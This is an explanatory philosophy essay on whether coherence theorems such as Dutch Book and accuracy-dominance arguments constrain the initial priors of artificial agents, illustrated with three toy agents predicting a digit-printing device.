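# Do coherence theorems constrain the prior beliefs of artificial agents?

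## What are credences, priors and coherence theorems?

A coherence theorem is a mathematical result that links a breach of certain axioms to a defect in the agent that breaches them. Some of these theorems concern degrees of belief and use the axioms of probability; others concern choices and use axioms about preference. The best-known defect is a financial one. If an agent's degrees of belief break the probability axioms, a bookmaker can put together bets that each look fair to the agent and that jointly lose it money however the world turns out. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed that argument in the 1920s and 1930s, and philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have since used it and its relatives to argue that a rational agent's beliefs must behave like probabilities. (Whether all these results deserve the name "coherence theorem" is a matter of dispute.)

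On their face, the theorems are about how beliefs fit together. But an agent also has priors, the degrees of belief it holds before seeing any evidence, and these affect how it interprets the evidence it later sees. The question is whether the theorems bear on priors too. Philosophers have long argued over what should govern priors, and they call this "the problem of the priors". In AI the problem is also practical, because an artificial agent gets its priors from a designer or a training process.

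### Credences and the probability axioms

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 70% sure that she switched off the gas has a credence of 0.7 in that proposition. An agent's credence function, Cr for short, assigns a credence to every proposition on which the agent has an opinion. It helps to picture a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is actual, and to treat each proposition as the set of possibilities in which it is true. The three axioms are then:

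- Non-negativity: no proposition has a credence below 0.
- Normalization: a proposition that is true in every possibility has credence 1.
- Finite additivity: if two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the two credences.

The probability axioms also have less obvious consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a person who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. "More than five" is true if Eliot wrote exactly six or more than six. By additivity, the credence in it is the sum of the credences in those two possibilities. Neither can be negative, so the sum can't be smaller than the credence in "more than six". This person has therefore violated the axioms, perhaps without noticing.

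Credences are coherent if they satisfy the probability axioms. A coherent agent may still be ignorant, biased or wrong about nearly everything. De Finetti originally used "incoherent" for degrees of belief that expose their holder to a sure loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. Writers now often use the word for credences that violate the axioms, because the betting theorem links violating the axioms to exposure to a sure loss. Probabilism is the claim that rationality requires coherent credences.

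### Updating on evidence

An agent's conditional credence in X given E is its confidence in X on the supposition that E is true. Where the credence in E is above 0, the standard formula is

$$Cr(X \mid E) = \frac{Cr(X \cap E)}{Cr(E)}$$

Conditionalization is the rule that an agent which learns E, and nothing else, should replace each old credence with the old credence conditional on E. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, the agent first sets its credence in every possibility that E rules out to zero, then multiplies its credences in the remaining possibilities by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. If it was twice as confident in one remaining possibility as in another, it still is afterwards.

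Bayes' rule is the same calculation in a form that suits hypotheses:

$$Cr(H \mid E) = \frac{Cr(E \mid H)\, Cr(H)}{Cr(E)}$$

Suppose an agent is certain that a coin has either a 0.4 or a 0.6 chance of landing heads, a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also uses, and gives each hypothesis credence 0.5. The coin lands heads. The new credence in the 0.4 hypothesis is 0.4 × 0.5 divided by (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), which is 0.4. Had the agent started with 0.9 in that hypothesis, the same toss would have left it at 0.36/0.42, or about 0.86. (In both sums the agent's credence in heads, given a hypothesis about the chance, equals that chance. This seems hard to object to, but it doesn't follow from the axioms. Philosophers treat it as a further norm, the Principal Principle.)

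The agent's credences before the toss are its prior, and its credences after the toss are its posterior. Both terms are relative to a piece of evidence, so when the coin is tossed again, the posterior from the first toss is the prior for the second. An agent's initial prior is the set of credences it has before it gets any evidence.

The idea of an initial prior is a little strange for human beings, since nobody remembers having a full set of credences and no evidence. *Taking risks and picking posteriors* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, distinguishes two readings of it. On the first, a person's credences are rational only if she actually started from a rational prior and updated it in a rational way. On the second, it is enough that some rational prior, updated in some rational way on her total evidence, would yield her current credences, even if she never held that prior. The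 second reading treats the initial prior as something closer to a standard for weighing evidence.

### What the theorems claim

Coherence theorems about belief come in three main families. Betting theorems show that an agent with incoherent credences is open to a Dutch Book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own credences but together lose money in every possible state of the world. A converse theorem shows that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to a coherent agent. Accuracy theorems show that, given a suitable measure of closeness, any incoherent credence function has a single alternative that is closer to the truth in every possible state of the world. Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, it chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility under some probability function.

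This last family fits an old idea of what a credence is. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability theory and epistemology* describes a person's degree of belief in a proposition as a measure of her willingness to act on it to get what she prefers. On that view, it's natural to infer beliefs from choices, but saying that the theorem's probability function is what the agent believes is a further step.

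All three families have a gap of this kind. A proof can show that incoherent credences come with some defect, but probabilism also needs the non-mathematical premise that this defect makes the credences irrational.

### Three agents and one device

A device prints a 1 or a 0 each time someone presses a button. It has printed 1 ten times in a row. Three agents have watched it, and all have coherent credences and update by conditionalization. What credence does each now give to the next digit being a 1?

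The frequency learner assumes that the device has some fixed chance $x$ of printing 1, independently on each press, and spreads its credence evenly over all values of $x$ from 0 to 1. Its initial credence in ten 1s in a row is the average of $x^{10}$ over that range:

$$\int_0^1 x^{10}\,dx = \frac{1}{11}$$

Its initial credence in eleven 1s is 1/12, by the same integral with an 11 in the exponent. The conditional credence in an eleventh 1, given ten, is therefore (1/12)/(1/11) = 11/12, or about 0.92. This is a case of Laplace's rule of succession, by which an agent that has seen $n$ successes in $N$ trials gives the next success a credence of $(n+1)/(N+2)$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Thomas Bayes himself chose the even spread because it makes every possible number of successes equally probable in advance. (That gives a shortcut to the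 1/11: ten prints can contain anything from zero to ten 1s, which is eleven possible counts.)

The fixed-odds agent treats each print as having an independent 1/2 chance of being a 1. Its initial credence is 1/1,024 that the first ten prints will all be 1s and 1/2,048 that the first eleven will, so after seeing ten 1s, its credence that the next print will be a 1 is 1/2. It would still be 1/2 after a million 1s. Both agents spread their credence evenly, but the fixed-odds agent does so over possible sequences of prints and the frequency learner over possible chances of a 1.

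The switch-expecting agent began with credence 0.9 that the device would print ten 1s and then nothing but 0s. It put the other 0.1 on the frequency learner's view. Its initial credence in ten 1s was

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \frac{1}{11} = \frac{10}{11}$$

and in eleven 1s it was 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1/12 = 1/120. Dividing the second by the first gives 11/1,200, or about 0.009. It is all but certain that the next print will be a 0.

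| Agent | Initial credence that the first print is 1 | Initial credence in ten 1s | Credence in another 1 after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency learner | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.917 |
| Fixed-odds agent | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Switch-expecting agent | 0.95 | 0.909 | 0.009 |

The switch-expecting agent has taken the evidence into account. The hypothesis it favours predicted ten 1s, and seeing them raised its credence in that hypothesis from 0.9 to 0.99. It has also been the best forecaster of the three so far, having given the observed run ten times the credence that the frequency learner gave it. How an agent should respond to evidence depends on its prior in less contrived cases too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology points out that after an agent has seen a hundred ravens, all black, probabilism and conditionalization don't settle whether it should become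 more or less confident that the next one is black.

The first column of the table shows that the frequency learner and the fixed-odds agent both start at 1/2. Both initially give a credence of 1/2 to a 1 at any single position, yet they learn in quite different ways. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes this point in *Inductive Bias* (2007) with urns of red and white balls. In his example, the first three balls drawn from an urn of ten are red. An agent that believed the urn held five balls of each colour now gives a credence of 2/7 that the next ball is red, while one that reasons by Laplace's rule gives 4/5. Both would have given 1/2 before the first draw.

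So the 1/2 can't be the whole prior. In *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky identifies the prior with a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, and he shows how to extract one from any program that outputs a probability for the next observation given the past ones. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities the program gives to each observation in turn. For the sequence 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the frequency learner gives 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/60. The fixed-odds agent's probabilities multiply to 1/32. Repeating this for every sequence of length ten gives a table of 1,024 probabilities that determines every prediction the program would make about ten prints.

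### Who supplies the starting point

People get their starting points from evolution and upbringing, and nobody picks them. With an artificial agent somebody does, or at least somebody sets up the process that does. The designer of an explicitly Bayesian system has to write a prior down, and may find little to go on: Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, observes that the usual statistical guidelines for choosing one are not always available and can fail, particularly in complex situations. (He recommends a single universal prior, the work of Ray Solomonoff, which favours simple hypotheses.)

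A program that outputs probabilities for its next observation has, by Yudkowsky's construction, a prior over sequences, even if its designer never thought about one. In machine learning, the assumptions about its domain that a system brings to the data are called its inductive bias, and it is well known in the field that a learning algorithm without any is ineffective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on induction cites a related result: if all logically possible sequences of future events are equally probable, as the fixed-odds agent assumes, every learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2, the same as random guessing.

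A trained system's state at release is a prior relative to the evidence it encounters later, but that state already reflects the evidence in its training data. An initial prior would have to come from the architecture and the learning procedure.

### Three senses of "constrain"

The claim that coherence theorems constrain an agent's initial prior could mean, at its weakest, that the prior must be coherent. This requires more than it may seem to. Ten prints have 1,024 possible sequences of outcomes, and every set of those sequences is a proposition, which makes $2^{1024}$ propositions, a number with 309 digits. Once the agent has settled its credences in the individual sequences, additivity fixes all the rest. But the credences in the sequences can be any 1,024 non-negative numbers that sum to 1, so the agent can choose 1,023 of them freely within that limit. All three agents have coherent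 priors.

A stronger claim is that some coherent priors are also impermissible. This might exclude the fixed-odds agent's prior because the agent never learns, or the switch-expecting agent's prior because it is oddly confident in a switch after exactly ten prints, while still permitting many others. Subjective Bayesians, including de Finetti, hold that every coherent prior is permissible. Objective Bayesians accept a norm beyond coherence, roughly that an agent should spread its credence evenly over certain possibilities unless it has a reason not to.

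The strongest claim is that exactly one prior is rational. This is the uniqueness thesis applied to an agent with no evidence. The thesis is that, for any body of evidence, exactly one credence function is rational, and permissivism is its denial. If uniqueness holds, at most one of the three agents started out rational. Objective Bayesians needn't accept uniqueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts Rudolf Carnap and E. T. Jaynes among those who wanted norms beyond coherence without committing to uniqueness.

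The axioms alone give no reason to prefer the frequency learner to the switch-expecting agent. To rule out the switch-expecting agent, a coherence theorem would have to show a defect in credences that already satisfy the axioms. Otherwise, the case against that agent would have to rest on some other principle.

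## Does the threat of a sure loss require coherent credences?

The betting theorems are the oldest attempt to find a defect in incoherent credences, and the simplest example involves two tickets. An agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. The agent considers 60 cents a fair price and buys the ticket. By the same reasoning, it pays 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't rain. The agent has spent $1.20, and exactly one ticket will win, so it gets back $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not it rains.

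Its two credences add up to 1.2, and the axioms require them to add up to 1. Had they added up to less than 1, say 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets instead. The agent would have sold the pair for 80 cents and then owed a dollar on one of them. (A fair price, in this argument, is one at which the agent is willing to trade in either direction.)

Ramsey mentioned the possibility of such a book only in passing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy this has led to much confusion about what he meant it to show. De Finetti gave it more weight, and defined a person's degree of belief as her betting quotient, which is the price of a ticket divided by the amount it pays if it wins. On that definition, a result about prices is also a result about beliefs.

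### A book for each axiom

The Dutch Book theorem extends this result to every violation of the axioms. Its proof is a recipe for each axiom.

- Non-negativity: suppose the agent values a one-dollar ticket on some proposition at minus 10 cents. It will then pay someone 10 cents to take such a ticket from it. It loses 10 cents if the proposition is false and 1.10 dollars if it is true.
- Normalization: suppose the agent values a ticket that is certain to win at 90 cents. It sells the ticket for 90 cents and has to pay out a dollar. If it values the ticket at 1.10 dollars, the bookmaker sells it one.
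- Finite additivity: someone is about to draw a ball from an urn, and the agent has credence 0.3 in red, 0.2 in blue and 0.6 in "red or blue". It buys the "red or blue" ticket for 60 cents and sells the two single-colour tickets for 30 and 20. It is now down 10 cents, and the draw can't change that. If the ball is red or blue, the agent collects a dollar and pays out a dollar; otherwise no ticket pays. Had its credence in "red or blue" been below 0.5, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade.

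De Finetti extended the method to conditional credences. He used a bet that the parties cancel, with a refund, if its condition turns out to be false. Suppose an agent that has not yet seen the digit-printing device at work has credence 0.5 that the first print will be a 1 and credence 0.3 that the first two both will. By the ratio formula, its conditional credence in a second 1, given a first, should be 0.6. But it will pay 80 cents for a dollar ticket on a second 1 that is void unless the first print is a 1. The bookmaker sells it that ticket, buys from it a dollar ticket on two 1s for 30 cents, and sells it, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays 80 cents if the first print is a 1. The agent's gains and losses, in cents, are then:

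| First two prints | Conditional ticket | Ticket on two 1s | Ticket on a first 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, then 1 | +20 | −70 | +40 | −10 |
| 1, then 0 | −80 | +30 | +40 | −10 |
| 0, then either | 0 | +30 | −40 | −10 |

All three trades take place before the first print, so this book doesn't settle how the agent should change its credences afterwards.

### Coherent agents are safe

The threat of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent only if coherent agents don't face the same threat. Alan Hájek illustrates this in his survey of Dutch Book arguments. Everyone who violates a given rule will eventually die, but that is no reason to obey it, because those who obey it die too. The argument therefore also needs the converse theorem, which Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955. It states that no finite set of bets at a coherent agent's prices is certain to lose.

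The idea behind it is short. When a coherent agent bets at its own prices, each bet has an expected gain of zero by its own credences. Expected gains add up, so any finite set of these bets also has an expected gain of zero. A set that lost money in every possibility would have an expected gain below zero. So there isn't one. (With infinitely many bets, or with bets spread over time, even a coherent agent can sometimes face a sure loss.)

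The converse theorem matters at least as much as the original for the question of priors. It applies to the frequency learner, the fixed-odds agent and the switch-expecting agent. After ten 1s, the switch-expecting agent will accept a little under one cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if the next print is a 1. That may be a terrible trade, but it isn't a sure loss, because the next print may be a 0. Even if that agent's initial prior is flawed, no finite Dutch Book can show it.

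### From a sure loss to irrationality

On Hájek's account, getting from the theorems to probabilism requires three further premises: that an agent's credences match its betting prices, that an agent whose prices allow a Dutch book is open to sure losses, and that being open to them is irrational. Philosophers have attacked all three. In *Spelling out a Dutch Book argument* (2018), Schwarz wrote that he knew of no satisfactory statement of the argument and attempted his own.

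The obvious reply to the threat is that hardly anyone meets a bookmaker who knows her credences and wants her money, and anyone who does can turn down the bets. Hájek compares the threat to the possibility of a painful death in Venice. Staying away from Venice would prevent that death, but the mere possibility of it gives you no reason to stay away. Whether you have a reason depends on how likely you think such a death is, and probabilism is not supposed to dictate how common anyone thinks predatory bookmakers are.

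Some defenders have therefore imagined an agent that has to post odds and accept whatever bets an opponent chooses. Even then, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the opponent might choose bets that the agent is sure to win. If the opponent wants to win and plays well, the agent must post coherent odds, but its credences needn't match them. Someone forced to bet on a mathematical claim that she knows to be either provable or refutable may do best to post 0 or 1 and hope she is right, even though a credence in between fits her evidence better.

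A sure loss also isn't always the worst option. Hájek observes that losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars, and coherence by itself doesn't stop an agent from making bets that bad. He also repeats the philosopher David Christensen's example of the Bayesian Thought Police, who torture people for violating the probability axioms. Violating the axioms would then be unwise, but nobody would conclude that the victims' beliefs were defective as beliefs.

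The premise that credences match betting prices is also doubtful. Someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home may sensibly overpay for a chance of winning it, without being more confident of winning. Prices for conditional bets can also differ from conditional credences. You may think that if the CIA is spying on you, you will probably never know, because the CIA is good at hiding such things. Yet you would pay a lot for a bet that you will know, conditional on the CIA spying on you, because the bet would be settled only if you found out about the spying, and then you would win.

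De Finetti could answer that a credence is a betting price. But sometimes it is reasonable for a person's prices not to add up, and on his definition it would then be reasonable for her credences not to add up either. The M-Phi post *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) takes a more basic objection to the definition from Christensen. Someone who is highly confident that her partner loves her will probably bet on it at steep odds. She will also feel joy, plan to spend time with him and expect that they will still be together in five years. Any of these connections can fail while the others hold, and there is no reason to treat betting as the one that makes her state of mind a credence.

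Nearly every Dutch Book needs several bets, so it depends on what philosophers call the package principle, the assumption that the value of a set of bets is the sum of the values of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where this fails. A man has four dollars and needs two of them for his bus fare. He would stake two dollars on either of two wagers for a chance to win the price of a newspaper, but he won't take both, because he might lose all his money and have to walk home.

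One response is to set the bets' payoffs in utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, instead of money. That solves the bus fare problem, but not cases where placing one bet affects the chances of winning another. Hájek imagines being confident both that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates him betting on politics, so placing the first bet lowers his chance of winning the second. The usual way of defining utility also relies on a representation theorem, which is already an argument for coherent credences, so a Dutch Book argument that needed such a theorem would add little.

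### Sure gains

Hájek also gives a reverse version of the argument, which he calls the Czech Book argument. Suppose the agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain sells both tickets instead of buying them, at the same prices it regarded as fair before. It takes in $1.20, pays out $1, and is 20 cents better off whatever the weather. So every incoherent agent is open to a sure gain as well as a sure loss, while a coherent agent that trades at its own prices is open to neither. If the possible losses are a reason to be coherent, the possible gains look like an equally good reason not to be.

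He fixes this by considering bets that are fair *or favourable* by the agent's credences. This is more realistic, since an agent that will buy a ticket at a fair price will also buy it at a discount. An agent with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 will buy both tickets at 40 cents each, spending 80 cents to get back a dollar. Coherent agents can therefore make sure gains too, so incoherence loses its apparent advantage. Only incoherent agents can still face a sure loss. By a coherent agent's credences, every fair or favourable bet has an expected gain of at least zero, so no finite set of them can lose in every possibility.

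How much an incoherent agent's exposure matters in practice depends on who is trading with it.

### A loss as a sign of inconsistency

Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt, both following Ramsey, treat the bookmaker as a way to dramatize a fault in how the agent values its options. Ramsey wrote that the choices of someone who broke the laws of probability would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered". In the urn case, the "red or blue" ticket pays the same as the pair of single-colour tickets on every possible draw, yet the agent prices the first at 60 cents and the pair at 50. Armendt calls this divided-mind inconsistency. The agent has these conflicting valuations before anyone offers it a bet, so the fault remains even if it declines the bets or the bookmaker is generous.

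This reply answers the objections about the missing bookmaker and the Czech Book well, but not the one about the bus fare. The agent values the pair of tickets at 50 cents only if it adds their separate values of 30 and 20 cents. Someone who rejects the package principle can value the tickets at 30 and 20 cents separately and at 60 cents as a pair without giving the same thing two values. So the reply assumes that values are additive, though not that credences are. Armendt accepts this and thinks the assumption usually holds.

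Brian Hedden has raised a point that comes closer to a charge of circularity. A bet is fair if its expected gain is zero, and the standard calculation weights the possible loss by one minus the credence in winning. For the rain ticket at 60 cents, that gives

$$0.6 \times 0.40 - 0.4 \times 0.60 = 0$$

But this agent's credence in no rain is 0.6. If it weights each outcome by its actual credence in that outcome, it gets

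$$0.6 \times 0.40 - 0.6 \times 0.60 = -0.12$$

and it should refuse the ticket. The premise that it regards 60 cents as fair therefore builds in part of the conclusion, namely that credences in a proposition and its negation sum to 1. (Ramsey's followers can take some comfort from the arithmetic. If the agent works out what the ticket is worth before subtracting the price, it gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.6 × 0, or exactly 60 cents. Whether the trade looks fair to it depends on how it sets out the sum, which is very much the kind of thing Ramsey found absurd.)

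Christensen (1996), in *Dutch Book Arguments De-Pragmatized*, doubted that the fault in incoherent credences had anything to do with preferences. A person who is more confident in P than in "P or Q" has made an intellectual mistake, even if she has no preferences. He proposed that a credence *sanctions* certain odds as fair. Other things being equal, someone with credence 2/3 in a proposition should judge a bet on it at two to one to be fair, though she may have good reasons not to take it. If her beliefs sanction a set of odds that anyone could exploit by reasoning alone, something is wrong with them.

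Christensen conceded that this argument is far from a knock-down proof. The package principle again poses a problem, since beliefs might sanction each of two bets alone but not both together. He later restricted the argument to "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally, and then extended the conclusion to everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the defect lies in the simple agent's combination of beliefs and preferences, so the same beliefs might be harmless with other preferences.

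Mahtani's *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* stays closer to ordinary logic. A set of sentences is logically inconsistent if no interpretation of its non-logical words makes them all true. "All pencils are fish" is false but would be true if "pencils" meant cats and "fish" meant mammals, so believing it is a factual mistake, not a logical one. Mahtani applies the same test to bets, so an agent's credences are at fault only if the agent would accept as fair a set of bets that loses money under every interpretation. In her example, Alan has credence 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. He would therefore accept as fair a price of £1.10 for two tickets, one on each claim, that each pay £1 if the claim is true. Exactly one ticket pays out whatever "whales" means, so he loses 10p under every interpretation.

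The test is stricter than the usual one because, under the usual one, an agent could count as at fault merely for lacking perfect knowledge of her own mind. Mahtani imagines a bookmaker who knows only what is in a spreadsheet of the agent's credences. Charlotte has credence 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she isn't certain what that credence is, and gives only 0.8 to its being 0.75. The bookmaker buys from her, for 80p, a ticket that pays £1 if it is 0.75. He can tell from the spreadsheet that she will accept and lose 20p. On Mahtani's account she is not at fault, because she would win the bet under a different interpretation of the word "credence". Alan's case still depends on his accepting two bets together, so it still relies on the package principle.

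### When the agent is artificial

The objection that nobody meets a clever bookmaker is much weaker for an artificial agent that trades or negotiates for its owner. Hájek describes a game, based on a proposal of de Finetti's, in which the agent first reveals its credences and an opponent then chooses the bets. The opponent can force a sure loss if and only if the credences are incoherent. A deployed agent may be in much the same position. Anyone who can query it can learn its prices before trading, and anyone who has a copy can search for incoherent prices in private. A loss of 20 cents per trade comes to 200,000 dollars over a million trades. Incoherent credences also make sure gains possible, but that matters little when the opponent chooses which side of each bet to take.

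A designer could still have the agent reject any set of trades with a sure loss, or could convert its incoherent estimates into coherent prices before anyone sees them. This makes the gap between prices and credences wider than it is for people. The threat of exploitation gives the designer a reason to make the prices coherent, but the internal states behind them can stay as they are. A system that only makes forecasts and has no stake in any bet doesn't face that threat. If its incoherent forecasts are irrational, it must be for a reason like Christensen's.

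Trades that together guarantee a loss are harder to decline when an agent runs as several copies. Suppose one copy buys the rain ticket and another buys the no-rain ticket. Each has paid a price it considers fair, and neither can find a sure loss in its own records, but their owner is down 20 cents. The agent can catch the loss only if the copies pool their records. The package principle is more plausible for an owner who makes many small bets from a large budget, because an extra dollar is worth about the same whatever happens, so the bus-fare problem mostly disappears. The problem returns if thousands of copies draw on the same budget at once, because a bet that is affordable alone may not be affordable alongside all the others.

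Coherent agents with the same owner can also be certain to lose money between them. Christensen notes that a husband and wife who disagree may be jointly open to a Dutch Book, and that this doesn't make either of them irrational. Suppose one company owns both the frequency learner and the switch-expecting agent, and the device has just printed its tenth 1. A bookmaker buys a dollar ticket on another 1 from the switch-expecting agent for just under one cent, and sells an identical ticket to the frequency learner for about 92 cents. He keeps about 91 cents whichever digit comes next. The converse theorem rules out a sure loss on each agent's own bets, but not on their combined bets. The company could stop the losses by giving both agents the same prior, and either prior would work.

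## Does the aim of accuracy require coherent credences?

A forecasting system can be more or less accurate even if it never places a bet. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, Joyce (1998) argued for coherence on the basis of accuracy alone. He wanted a reason that would matter to someone who cared only about representing the world correctly.

An all-or-nothing belief is either right or wrong, and a near miss is as bad as any other. Joyce held that credences answer to a different standard, by which closeness counts. If it rains, a credence of 0.9 in rain was more accurate than one of 0.6. A perfectly accurate agent would have credence 1 in every truth and 0 in every falsehood. (It doesn't follow that agents should push their credences to the extremes, since full confidence in a falsehood is the worst error available.)

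### Measuring inaccuracy

The most popular measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which comes from a 1950 proposal for grading weather forecasts. It is a penalty, so lower is better. For each proposition, take the distance between the agent's credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true proposition and 0 for a false one. Then square the distances and add them up:

$$B(Cr, w) = \sum_{X} \left(v_w(X) - Cr(X)\right)^2$$

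Here $v_w(X)$ is the truth value of X in the possible state of the world $w$.

The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain has a penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, because exactly one of the two propositions is true. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have a penalty of 0.50 either way. The agent can therefore work out, without knowing whether it will rain, that its credences are less accurate than they could be.

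De Finetti and Leonard Savage had already used squared penalties in a game about money. A player gets a dollar for reporting a number for each of several propositions, and repays part of it once the truth is known. In Joyce's example, the player reports 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation, and repays half the Brier score in dollars. She repays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 if it is false. If she had reported 0.7 and 0.3, she would have repaid 9 or 49 cents, a penny less either way. Joyce used the same mathematics to measure inaccuracy instead of money owed.

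A worked example from Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, fits the reader who was more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. Let her credences be 0.95 and 0.55, and compare them with the coherent pair 0.6 and 0.9:

| Number of novels | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.6 and 0.9 |
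|---|---|---|
| More than six | 0.205 | 0.17 |
| Exactly six | 1.105 | 0.37 |
| Five or fewer | 1.205 | 1.17 |

The coherent pair wins in every row, though in two of them not by much.

### Strict propriety

Squaring the errors matters because it makes an agent with coherent credences expect those credences to be the most accurate. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in rain, and the penalty counts only that credence. The agent expects a penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if it stays at 0.6. It expects a penalty of 0.2425 if it moves to 0.65, and any other move would also raise the expected penalty. An inaccuracy measure is strictly proper if, for every coherent credence function, an agent with that function expects it, and only it, to score best.

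If the distances are not squared, the expected penalty is 0.48 at a credence of 0.6, 0.47 at 0.65 and 0.40 at 1, so an agent trying to minimise it would raise every credence above 0.5 to 1. This measure also absurdly favours some incoherent credences over coherent ones. In an example from *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017), someone is about to draw a ball from an urn that holds one red, one green and one blue ball. An agent with credence 1/3 in each colour has a total distance from the truth of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. An agent with credence 0 in each colour is incoherent, but its total is only 1 whichever ball is drawn, because it is wrong by 1 about that ball's colour and by nothing about the other two.

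### The dominance theorem

Predd and colleagues proved that this can't happen with a continuous, strictly proper measure that adds up the penalties for individual propositions. Their theorem covers any finite set of propositions and runs in both directions:

- If a credence function is incoherent, some coherent one has a lower penalty in every possible state of the world.
- If a credence function is coherent, no other function even weakly dominates it.

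*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) later derived an argument of this kind without assuming that the total penalty is a sum.

The proof is geometric. With two propositions, rain and no rain, every pair of credences is a point in a square. The two ways the world could be are the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent pairs form the straight line between them. With more propositions the picture has more dimensions, but de Finetti showed that the coherent credence functions are still exactly the weighted averages of the corners that represent possible worlds. An incoherent function lies outside that region. Draw a line from it to the nearest point inside. At that nearest point, the angle between this line and a line to any of the corners is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the incoherent function to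 each corner is then at least the squared distance from the nearest coherent function to that corner, plus the squared length of the line. For the rain agent, the nearest coherent point is (0.5, 0.5) and the sum is

$$0.52 = 0.50 + 0.02$$

For other strictly proper measures, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*. Take a convex curve $\varphi$, draw its tangent at the credence $x$, and measure the gap between curve and tangent at the truth value $y$:

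$$d(y, x) = \varphi(y) - \varphi(x) - \varphi'(x)(y - x)$$

When $\varphi(x) = x^2$, this equals $(y - x)^2$. Other curves give other measures, and the inequality used above holds for all of them.

The second half of the theorem follows from strict propriety. When expected penalties are calculated from a coherent function's own credences, every alternative has a higher expected penalty than that function. An alternative whose penalty was at least as low in every possible world would have an expected penalty at least as low, so no such alternative exists.

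The argument needs this converse, as the Dutch Book argument does. In *Replies to commentators on Accuracy and the Laws of Credence*, Pettigrew (2018) illustrates why with an example. God asks you to name a whole number and gives you that many units of whatever you value. Whichever number you pick, a higher one would have been better. It would be unfair to call you irrational for picking 99 just because you could have picked 100, since 100 has the same fault.

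But the converse also applies to the frequency learner, the fixed-odds agent and the switch-expecting agent. Suppose that, after ten 1s, we add up the penalties for each agent's credences in a 1 and in a 0 on the next print. If a 1 comes up, the total is about 0.01 for the frequency learner, 0.50 for the fixed-odds agent and 1.96 for the switch-expecting agent. If a 0 comes up, the totals are about 1.68, 0.50 and 0.0002. Each of the two confident agents does best in one case and worst in the other, and the fixed-odds agent comes second in both. Likewise, over any finite set of propositions, each agent's initial prior is more accurate than any given rival in at least one possible world.

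### Why use a strictly proper measure?

Levinstein considers strict propriety the weak point of the argument. It is hard to extract from the bare idea of closeness to the truth, and it excludes both the plain sum of distances and ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the Brier score. (Excluding the second makes no difference to dominance. Taking a square root never changes which of two credence functions is closer to the truth in a given world, so Euclidean distance condemns exactly the same functions as the Brier score. Strict propriety is sufficient for the theorem, then, but not necessary.)

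Joyce's original paper instead claimed that if two credence functions are equally inaccurate in some world, the function halfway between them must be more accurate there than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* reports Patrick Maher's objection that Joyce's reasons support only the weaker claim that the halfway function is at least as accurate as both. Maher showed that some inaccuracy measures meet this weaker condition and all of Joyce's others but don't support the dominance argument.

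In 2009 Joyce gave another argument, this time starting from objective chance. He argued that any coherent credence function could match the true chances, and that an agent whose only evidence was that a function matched them should adopt it. He concluded that every coherent function is the only rational response to some possible evidence. No legitimate measure, then, can rank an alternative to a coherent function at least as high in every world, because switching to the alternative would be permissible and the original would not be the only rational response. Hájek replied that some propositions, such as those about the chances themselves, may not have chances. The encyclopedia adds the case of a mischievous god who convinces an agent that some incoherent function is the only rational response to its evidence. The same reasoning would then rule out any measure that ranked an alternative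 to that incoherent function at least as high in every world. One can limit the argument to coherent functions, but that assumes what the argument was meant to establish.

In his second argument, Joyce chooses an accuracy measure on which no coherent credence function is dominated, so the measure cannot rule out any coherent prior. He justifies this choice on the grounds that each coherent function is rational given some evidence. That leaves open whether each is rational as a prior, before any evidence.

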